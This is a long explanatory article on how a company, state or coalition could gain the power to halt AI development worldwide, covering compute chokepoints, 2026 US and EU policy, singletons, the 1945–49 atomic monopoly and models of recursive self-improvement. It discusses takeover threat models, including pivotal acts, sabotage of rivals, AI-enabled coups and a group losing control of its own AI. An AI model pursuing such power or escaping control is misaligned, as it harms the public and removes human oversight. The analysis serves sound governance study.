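# How one actor or coalition could gain control over advanced AI development worldwide

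## What control over AI development worldwide would consist of

Control over advanced AI development worldwide is the ability of one company, state, coalition or small group to decide whether anyone else may build the most capable AI systems. Nobody has it today. Writers on AI have discussed it since the early 2000s and disagree sharply about it. Some think humanity will not survive advanced AI unless somebody can stop everyone else from building it carelessly. Others think anyone able to do that could also rule without limits, and they see that as the disaster to avoid. Others expect nobody to gain this control, because they think rivals will always catch up.

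The activity to be controlled is frontier AI development, which means building the most capable general AI systems of the day. Few companies can afford it, and all of them depend on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Control looks possible because of that dependence. Nobody could stop people everywhere from writing software, but it would be easier to stop a few dozen firms from equipping very large data centres with specialised chips.

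### Three ways to make others stop

The power to halt is the ability to make others stop frontier AI development. Its holder can use law, control of what developers need, or force. (Pacing is the milder relative: deliberately limiting the rate at which frontier capabilities improve, without stopping.)

The US government showed in June 2026 what halting AI development by law might look like. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two new models from Anthropic, a leading American AI company. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that it "must abruptly disable" both models for all its customers, the publication Transformer reported in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to the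 British think tank Chatham House in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The directive restricted only access to the two models, so Anthropic's American staff could go on building the next one.

An actor could also control AI development through its inputs, some of which come from very few suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. Electricity is another such input, since data centres generally need a grid connection to train models.

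The United States already restricts chip exports to China. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors. That would only delay Chinese developers, and it encourages them to find substitutes for the restricted chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

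An actor can use force, including sabotage by hacking, against an AI project without controlling its supply chain or having jurisdiction over it. In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad in Operation Opera to keep Iraq from building a bomb. A reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on a book about AI, suggested something similar for an AI project about to pull ahead. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale judges frontier AI development quite vulnerable to both physical and cyber attack. MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a proposed form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, relies on that vulnerability.

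### Why AI might differ from other industries

Control over AI development raises fears for the world order that government restrictions on many other technologies do not. These fears come from a few linked ideas about how AI will develop.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some writers use the term only for a system that outthinks all of humanity combined. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists established companies such as Meta and Alibaba among those that openly aim to build superintelligence.

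Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This works imperfectly with today's models. Imperfect alignment would be more dangerous in a superintelligence, because a system that plans better than its operators could outmanoeuvre any attempt to control it. According to Amadori and colleagues, almost every expert who thinks superintelligence is near accepts this, but they disagree about whether anyone will solve alignment in time.

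Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would also be better at designing machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast growth in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. If that happened, the process itself might widen the lead of a company that was slightly ahead at the start.

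Who ends up in control depends heavily on how fast AI self-improvement would go. Early theorists pictured a program that rewrites its own code and becomes strongly superintelligent within hours or weeks. Pimpale expects it to take months to years instead, because today's systems need long and costly training. In that time, several projects could be accelerating at once, and the leader might not be far ahead of the others.

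### Singletons, decisive advantages and something smaller

Most of this debate uses the term "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

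Bostrom's concept of a singleton is deliberately broad and includes a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A singleton might contain as much variety as a liberal state does. All versions can solve global coordination problems, and this was Bostrom's main reason for wanting a good one. Separate states with no authority above them may be unable to stop a ruinous arms race that each would rather avoid. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

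In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how a single AI project might gain such control. He called the necessary lead a decisive strategic advantage, which Grace summarises as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A project with this advantage could use it to form a singleton, but would not have to. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He argued that a gap of that size, though harmless in an ordinary industry, could become decisive if AI capability increased fast enough.

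Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually diffuse. A small group with a better method still does less research than the rest of the world combined, and it normally sells or leases what it has. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. One reader replied that the team would not have to outproduce the world economy if it could dominate a small, well-chosen part of it.

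That reply also applies to the power to halt, which is narrower than either of Bostrom's concepts. An actor needs control over only one industry and its suppliers to have this power. It doesn't need to be able to tax anyone, defeat every army or survive a revolt at home. An international agency that could shut down any large training run on Earth would have the power to halt in full but would be far from a singleton. Any singleton would also have this power.

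Pimpale thinks the smaller power can grow into the larger one. He redefines decisive strategic advantage as the unilateral ability, together with the plausible political will, to halt all others from developing stronger technology while continuing one's own. He argues that such an actor will eventually dominate because it alone keeps improving. On his definition, even an enforceable treaty could confer the advantage if it set up one joint project, punished defectors and left the leading members in charge. But the definition requires the actor to continue its own development, and a body that stops everyone, including itself, gains no lead from doing so. Its inspectors and enforcers would still have considerable power, which someone would have to oversee.

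### The field in December 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead AI development. Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among them, while in China dozens of firms, from Alibaba and ByteDance to small start-ups, produce competitive models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up its score on a common capability index and counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American one,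 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Using a different measure, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Three or four months is a reasonable estimate of the present gap, which might widen to Ahmed's nine.

The gap between the three leaders is harder to measure. If Gul is right that OpenAI and Google are ahead of the Chinese firms, then on Raschka's index their public models trail Anthropic's by about three months at most. The index also doesn't suggest that the leaders are pulling away. Several major open-weight releases since 2024 arrived roughly two to six months behind, and the latest Chinese one came out 64 days behind. However, these figures cover only released models. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so there could be a lead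 that matters for control but isn't publicly known.

Open weights also limit what any halt could achieve, because an authority that forbids new training runs still cannot recall model files that thousands of people have already copied.

It is unclear who in the United States could legally stop one of these projects now. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), that part of the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing of AI development or release. The export directive against Anthropic followed ten days after the order, and critics likened it to such a licence, as Axios reported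 in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A Harvard Law Review blog essay questions the directive's legal basis, because it targeted the models themselves without identifying any controlled information that they might give out.

Since then the US government has relied on companies' promises. In September six companies, including the three leading developers, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes this commitment as part of a self-regulatory approach. On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines under an accord that *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) still calls nonbinding. But the administration also has a framework for AI models, which it had not published by mid-October, and *The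 Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) considers it effectively a licensing system.

Some US bills would grant firmer powers. Senate negotiators drafted one that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it deems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

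The European Union has the clearest written power. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power and fines of up to 3% of global turnover took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The power applies to what companies sell in Europe, so a company could comply in full and continue training models in Texas. Neither the EU nor the United States has legal authority over a laboratory in Hangzhou.

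### From a lead to a world without correction

Fears about control over AI usually string several events together. Laid end to end they run like this:

1. An actor gains a lead in capability, or a mandate from others to act on their behalf.
2. It brings off a fait accompli, a change completed before those who would oppose it can respond.
3. It makes the others stop.
4. It entrenches itself until the result is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse.
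5. Corrective feedback fades, meaning the information and pressure from rivals, critics, voters or subordinates that lets an authority find and fix its errors.

Stead and Hobbs use a shorter list for what they call extreme power concentration: AI lets a few people acquire power, they use it to disempower the majority, and the arrangement becomes structurally entrenched. The last item on the longer list goes back to Bostrom. He observed that when a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, foreign technology gradually comes in, and more successful societies give reformers examples to cite. Under a bad singleton, none of these correctives would operate because there would be no other societies outside it.

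Each step can fail even if the others succeed. An actor can lose its lead through stolen secrets or the ordinary spread of knowledge. A treaty could halt all developers openly, without a fait accompli. The June directive halted access to two models but collapsed before anything could become entrenched. An authority might also last for generations and still correct itself, as long-lived constitutional states do. Bostrom thought a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies within it to preserve that ability. Evidence that somebody will soon have a commanding lead is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of permanent rule.

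Some plans deliberately merge steps. A pivotal act is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a single large action that removes the danger from other AI projects, usually by stopping them. Such an act would be both the fait accompli and the halt. Secrecy also encourages merging steps. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while hidden, such as a drone swarm that an AI company has built without its government's knowledge. A state can threaten and bargain with a nuclear arsenal, but the company has to strike because a threat would reveal the swarm.

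### Who expects what

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence keeps control of it and gains overwhelming power over everyone else, enough to shut down all other AI programmes by threat or attack. People who hold the extinction doctrine share most of these expectations about speed and power but think no one will stay in control, so the likely result is human extinction or permanent subjugation. The replacement doctrine is the broadest. In it, AI takes over some or most human work, with large effects on jobs and wealth, but it gives no one a weapon that beats all others and does not end civilisation.

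These beliefs lead to different views of the power to halt AI development. People who fear extinction may want somebody to have it, as long as it also binds the holder. People who expect dominance tend to want their own side to get it first. People in the replacement camp may see the whole contest as a fantasy, and might cite Christiano's point about diffusion as one reason.

The survey draws on published statements rather than a count of experts, so it cannot show how common each view is. It also acknowledges that many experts hold views from more than one group. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written hopefully about democracies turning an AI lead into a durable advantage, and he has also put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%.

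This scheme has no separate doctrine for people who regard concentrated control as the catastrophe, but their concern appears within the other doctrines. In discussing the dominance doctrine, Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", since whoever commands a superintelligence could subvert the government that paid for it. The more general term is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power by using AI in place of the people it would otherwise need.

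The eight cases that follow mostly concern people who hold power through AI, rather than AI systems that hold it themselves. This distinction holds only if the AI systems are aligned. If a group stopped every rival and then lost control of its own system, no rival would be left to counter that system. Several of the plans below carry this risk.

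## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had a weapon that many people expected to decide any future war. This monopoly is the closest historical precedent for sole control over advanced AI. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the period for lessons about AI and similar technologies, partly because influential Americans seriously considered giving the monopoly up.

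The Soviet atomic programme went ahead even though American officials offered a treaty that would have ended national bomb programmes everywhere and tried to buy up the world's uranium. These officials also heard proposals to bomb the Soviet atomic plants.

### A monopoly with few bombs

The American arsenal was far smaller than almost anyone thought. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the country had about seven bombs in January 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. Military planners thought they would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The armed forces didn't have enough trained teams to assemble even the few bombs they had, and technical problems threatened for a time to close part of the Hanford reactor, which made the plutonium.

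Delivering the bombs would also have been hard. Soviet atomic facilities were widely scattered, American intelligence did not know where most of the worthwhile targets were, and Soviet radar and anti-aircraft defences kept improving.

Very few people knew how weak the American position was. One war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs. General Curtis LeMay complained that the air force struggled to plan for atomic bombing because nobody would tell it how many bombs existed or what kind they were. President Truman learned the real number only in 1947 and was visibly shocked. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts that even in 1949, Senator Brien McMahon said only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. Secrecy left Stalin unsure of the size of the stockpile,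 but it also prevented Congress, most of the military and, for a while, the president from noticing that American policy assumed more bombs than the country had.

### An authority that would own the mines

Some officials wanted to bargain while the United States was still ahead. According to a 1946 paper in the State Department's records, the American lead would shrink, so the country should act before others had the bomb. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, asked consultants for a plan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, drafted most of it.

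*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that inspection alone would fail, because a government could legally run the inspected plants and later switch them to making bombs. Its first principle was therefore that nations must not carry out the intrinsically dangerous activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would own and run uranium mining and refining, the plants that produced bomb material, and research on explosives. Under licence, nations could still do other research and run the safer power reactors.

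Ownership by the Authority makes cheating easier to prove. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any national mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to establish what it was for.

The Authority could have halted every bomb programme on Earth by controlling what those programmes needed. Oppenheimer's group did not expect the great powers to trust the Authority completely. They wanted its plants spread across countries in a strategic balance, so that no single state would have all of them if the Authority collapsed.

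Their plan relied on "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. Denatured fuel would have made it possible to separate safe work clearly from dangerous work. Other scientists correctly called the idea impractical soon after the plan became public.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had kept the plan's Authority but rewritten much of the rest.

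Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack. Under his plan, no member of the Security Council could veto action on atomic matters. The plan also returned mining and refining to private industry, which left the Authority with much less to own. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources first, with the United States giving up its bombs only at the end.

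The order of steps in the Baruch Plan did the most damage to its prospects. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, told Truman that the Soviets had only two cards to play, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium reserves, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Once the survey had revealed this information, the United States could have walked away, having given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

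Baruch spent most of his effort on the formal veto, which mattered less than the other powers' willingness to enforce the treaty. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight, whatever the voting rules were.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the reverse order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The proposal required the only country with bombs to disarm at the start, and historians doubt that Moscow expected anyone to accept it.

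The Soviet government had reasons to refuse the plan, which a better one might have addressed. The Americans would have kept making bombs through most of the transition, and inspectors would have learned where Soviet plants were, making the plants easier to attack. The United States and its allies also dominated the UN. The physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling body would in practice be American.

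Even a treaty that worked might have preserved the American advantage. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), written by a University of Maryland scholar for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, points out that only the United States had built a bomb. If the agreement had broken down, the United States would probably have won the race to rebuild, and other states would have known that in every crisis. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

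Stalin was probably unwilling to accept any plan for international control. He opposed foreign inspectors and had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had also lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012) describes a secret analysis from that October, in which the scientist Richard Tolman considered whether the United States should stop making bombs. He warned that a well-publicised stop followed by a restart would badly harm international relations.

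In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet cooperation, so the abstentions defeated it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think clearer policymaking would not have saved the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. They argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. Current draft treaties to halt superintelligence development have to deal with the same problem.

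### The case for striking first

Several prominent people argued instead for using force to keep the bomb out of Soviet hands, including Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and LeMay, and Winston Churchill while he was out of office. General Orval Anderson, who ran the Air War College, lectured in favour of attacking first and invited speakers who agreed. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

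The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the clearest version of the argument. He thought the two superpowers would eventually go to war, and that if both had atomic weapons, this war would be far worse than either world war. He concluded that the United States should act while it alone had the bomb. One listener remembered him calling outright for a nuclear attack, though Zaidi and Dafoe also describe him as wanting to threaten war as part of a peace plan. After 1949 Russell tended to deny having said such things, and he became a leading critic of American Cold War policy. According to the Office of Net Assessment study, his change of position was less inconsistent than it looks, because the argument only worked while the Soviets could not retaliate.

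The study takes seriously the question of why the United States did not impose the Baruch Plan by threatening to destroy one Soviet city after another until Stalin submitted. That would have been horrible, but it might have prevented the nuclear standoff that followed, with more than 10,000 warheads by 1959. Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act involves a similar tradeoff.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during its monopoly. It had too few bombs and didn't know where to drop them. A strike would probably have started a general war, in which the Soviet army would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year and millions of people would have died. The American public was tired of war. Many officials agreed with the diplomat George Kennan that Stalin was more patient than Hitler and that the West could contain him without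 fighting.

The Office of Net Assessment study argues that most of these explanations are incomplete. Truman could have put more resources into enlarging the arsenal if it was too small. Japan had surrendered after losing two cities, and Stalin privately feared American bombs. In the study's view, the main reason was that Americans did not see themselves as people who start wars. Gentile, writing about postwar air planning, found the same scruple among officers. Those who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it because striking first went against an American ideal.

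Moral scruples may explain why the United States didn't build an arsenal for a first strike in 1946. But even a president without scruples would have had only about 50 bombs and poor maps by 1948.

American overconfidence about how long the monopoly would last also protected the Soviet Union. One American war plan, Pincher, assumed that it would probably last until 1956, and many officials saw so little urgency that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Members of Congress began to speculate openly about preventive war only around February 1950, after the monopoly had ended. That year Time's *Background For War* gave the argument for it, which was that America's effective superiority would never be greater. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that better intelligence about Soviet progress would have made an earlier strike more likely. If so, telling a leader exactly how close its rivals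 are could endanger those rivals.

### How the monopoly shut out Britain

The United States withheld atomic knowledge from Britain, its closest ally, as well as from its enemy. Britain had been the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb, after two émigré physicists in Birmingham worked out in 1940 that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would be enough. But it lacked the steel and skilled workers to build one in wartime. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, and each country promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. A year later, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both sides ended it. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the Hyde Park agreement.

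In November 1945 Truman signed another promise, this one for "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. When the British then asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, as Arneson later explained to State Department colleagues in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Prime Minister Attlee protested that the Americans were happy to cooperate over uranium, which benefited them, but not to share information that would benefit Britain.

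In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved the American programme from the army to a civilian commission and made passing on "restricted data" punishable by penalties up to death. Senator McMahon's original bill had allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. After news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". According to a telegram in the State Department's records, the British Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained in June 1947 that Washington had not kept its promises, and an American diplomat answered that the law now prohibited full exchange.

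By then Britain had secretly decided to build its own bomb. Bevin told ministers in January 1947, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Britain still had some leverage, because it was receiving half the available uranium ore, far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. It gave up most of that leverage in January 1948, when a new agreement gave the United States the larger share of the ore. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, along with Britain's right to be asked before the bomb was used. Britain received information in nine agreed areas, but less than it wanted. That summer American bombers arrived at British bases during the Berlin airlift, with no clear agreement about how they might be used. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952 but had no lasting nuclear agreement with the United States until 1958.

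Congress wanted to keep atomic information secret, and the simplest rule was to share it with no other country. That rule excluded Britain without requiring any hostility towards it. A state that led in AI might also shut out its allies, whatever it had promised them while it needed their help.

### How the monopoly ended

In September 1944 the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They were off by about a year, as the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to take much longer, and likened their industry to an oxcart and America's to an automobile. A wartime joke in Washington was that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase.

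Groves also counted on a uranium shortage to slow the Soviets. The United States had tried to gain control of the known deposits, and he believed the Soviets would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use the low-grade ore left to them. But they found enough uranium in their own territory and in Czechoslovakia.

Spies helped the Soviets build their bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave them information about the bomb's design, and Brown thinks this largely explains how they could test an implosion bomb in 1949. Groves unintentionally helped them too, by supporting publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked, in August 1945. He thought it would mark out what people could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

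It remains unclear how much time the stolen information saved, because Soviet physicists were very capable. Even with that information, one historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one. Stalin was willing to pay, and after Hiroshima he wanted the bomb quickly, so the United States shortened its lead by demonstrating it.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Both sides of the AI debate use this history. Some people call for a Manhattan Project for AI, and in 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warn that this history is a single case and an imperfect match for AI.

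AI is easier to copy than the bomb was. Fuchs could pass on a design, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model's trained parameters could run it on existing hardware within days. Building the next model still takes compute, so advanced chips are the nearest equivalent of uranium, but Groves's mistake is a reason to be careful about relying on them for control. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) also stresses that nuclear energy is a well-defined set of techniques that need specific, unevenly distributed materials. Oppenheimer could at least try to separate the dangerous uses of those materials from the useful ones, whereas a single AI model may serve both.

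Nuclear weapons are also easier to detect than AI in some ways. Other states can detect a nuclear test, and Zaidi and Dafoe think nuclear programmes are easier to verify than AI projects. Even so, the United States knew little about Soviet progress until the Soviet test in 1949, and rivals might see no equivalent sign of an unreleased AI model. AI also hasn't caused a disaster comparable to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and much of the support for international control in 1945 came from people who had just seen what the bomb did to those cities.

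Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and already sell it around the world. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that international organisations like the UN are often poorly suited to including companies directly. A treaty between states would therefore have to bind firms through their governments. But a government that wanted to stop its own AI companies would have legal powers over them, while Truman had no such powers over the Soviet Union.

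The most important difference between the atomic monopoly and a lead in AI may be speed. Four years of monopoly gained the United States surprisingly little. The Americans were short of bombs, and Secretary of State Byrnes found that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets, who extended their influence across Eastern Europe anyway. The present AI lead is only a few months, but it could matter more because recursive self-improvement could widen it, whereas having bombs didn't help the Americans make more. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons stop yielding much extra advantage once a state can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point of that kind. The value of a short lead in AI therefore depends largely on how much of its own research a developer can automate.

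## A company that pulls ahead by automating its own research

A private company could gain control over AI development without a war or a treaty by pulling so far ahead that its rivals, and perhaps its own government, could no longer resist it. The argument for taking this seriously, even though the leading companies are about three months apart, is that a small lead could grow very quickly through recursive self-improvement.

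### The arithmetic of a short race

Suppose two companies improve their AI at the same speed, and one is three months ahead. The leader's systems then become good enough to make its research run ten times faster. The follower will reach the same threshold three months later. By then, the leader will have made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old pace.

Once the follower crosses the threshold, it speeds up tenfold too, and the gap stops growing. It is still three months behind, but at the new pace that equals thirty months of progress at the old one. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a model of given performance has historically fallen roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a company three months ahead needs about a quarter less compute than its follower for the same result, and one thirty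 months ahead needs about a sixteenth as much. About thirty months separate GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, from the best models of late 2026.

If a follower retraces the leader's path three months late, the gap between them equals the leader's progress over the latest three months, so it widens when the leader speeds up. If the leader's research goes from ten to twenty times the old pace and stays there, the gap grows from thirty months of old-pace progress to sixty. If research then slows to twice the old pace because the easy improvements are gone, the gap shrinks to six. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage before its research slowed.

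A real speed-up would be more gradual than this, which would give everyone else more warning. Thirty months of progress also wouldn't by itself give the leader power over others. The leader would still have to turn better AI into a way to make them stop, such as the ability to break into their data centres, buy up their chips or win over the government that regulates them.

### When research feeds on itself

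Whether research could speed up this much depends on a race between two effects. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard way to model this, which comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of compute, and let L be the total amount of research labour. Then software improves at the rate

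dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for researcher productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero because good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

Davidson and colleagues apply this to a time when AI does research as well as people do. Research labour is then compute multiplied by software efficiency, so better software adds researchers. If compute stays fixed, the equation becomes

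dA/dt = k · A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

This r is the returns parameter. When r is exactly 1, software efficiency grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. That percentage rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. So research feeds on itself, even with no new chips, if λ is larger than β. In other words, each doubling of research effort must at least double the efficiency of the software.

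A small difference in r can determine whether software progress speeds up or slows down. As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, which makes r 1.2. By the time software has become ten times as efficient, its growth rate is about 1.6 times its initial value. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8, and the growth rate falls by more than a third over the same tenfold gain.

With r above 1, the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Probably nobody in the field expects that literally, but Ord thinks the equation is misleading even as an approximation, because it leaves out how long each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. In an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and after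 four years they have made infinitely many. This is possible only because the length of each round shrinks towards zero. Ord proves that if rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, growth stays finite on every date, however much each round adds.

He thinks such a minimum is very likely. Redesigning the software tools around a model may take seconds, but a better pretraining process takes months and a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. He therefore thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, then settle into a steady but much faster exponential, and finally level off.

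This matters less for control than it might seem, because the worked example relied only on a constant tenfold speed-up. Ord himself warns that such a speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year. One danger he lists is a winner-take-all contest between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not given enough evidence for it. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping chips improving at their historical rate took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. A process with several essential parts can go only as fast as the slowest of them. Chips and energy have physical limits. Performance has also often improved far more slowly than hardware, with exponential growth in computing power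 producing roughly linear gains in chess and Go.

The model already includes the point about ideas as β, so the dispute there is over its size. Thorstad's bottlenecks resemble Ord's minimum generation time. The chess example is weaker, because players' ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. As Ord points out, the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Together, Thorstad's objections are strong against indefinite growth. But to rule out a decisive lead, the limits he describes would have to take effect before research had sped up about tenfold, and he does not show that they would.

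Estimates of r may also be unreliable because they draw on past software progress, which may have depended partly on growth in compute. Many improvements to training methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, so software progress could slow if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, too short a time for scale to change much. He asks the companies to publish data that would settle the question. But Ord shows that returns measured over a limited period cannot prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out.

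### Scarce compute and better experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With compute fixed, ten times as much research labour yields only about 3.5 times the progress, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 66 times the labour. If this is roughly right, a company cannot reach the threshold in the worked example just by running more copies of a good AI programmer.

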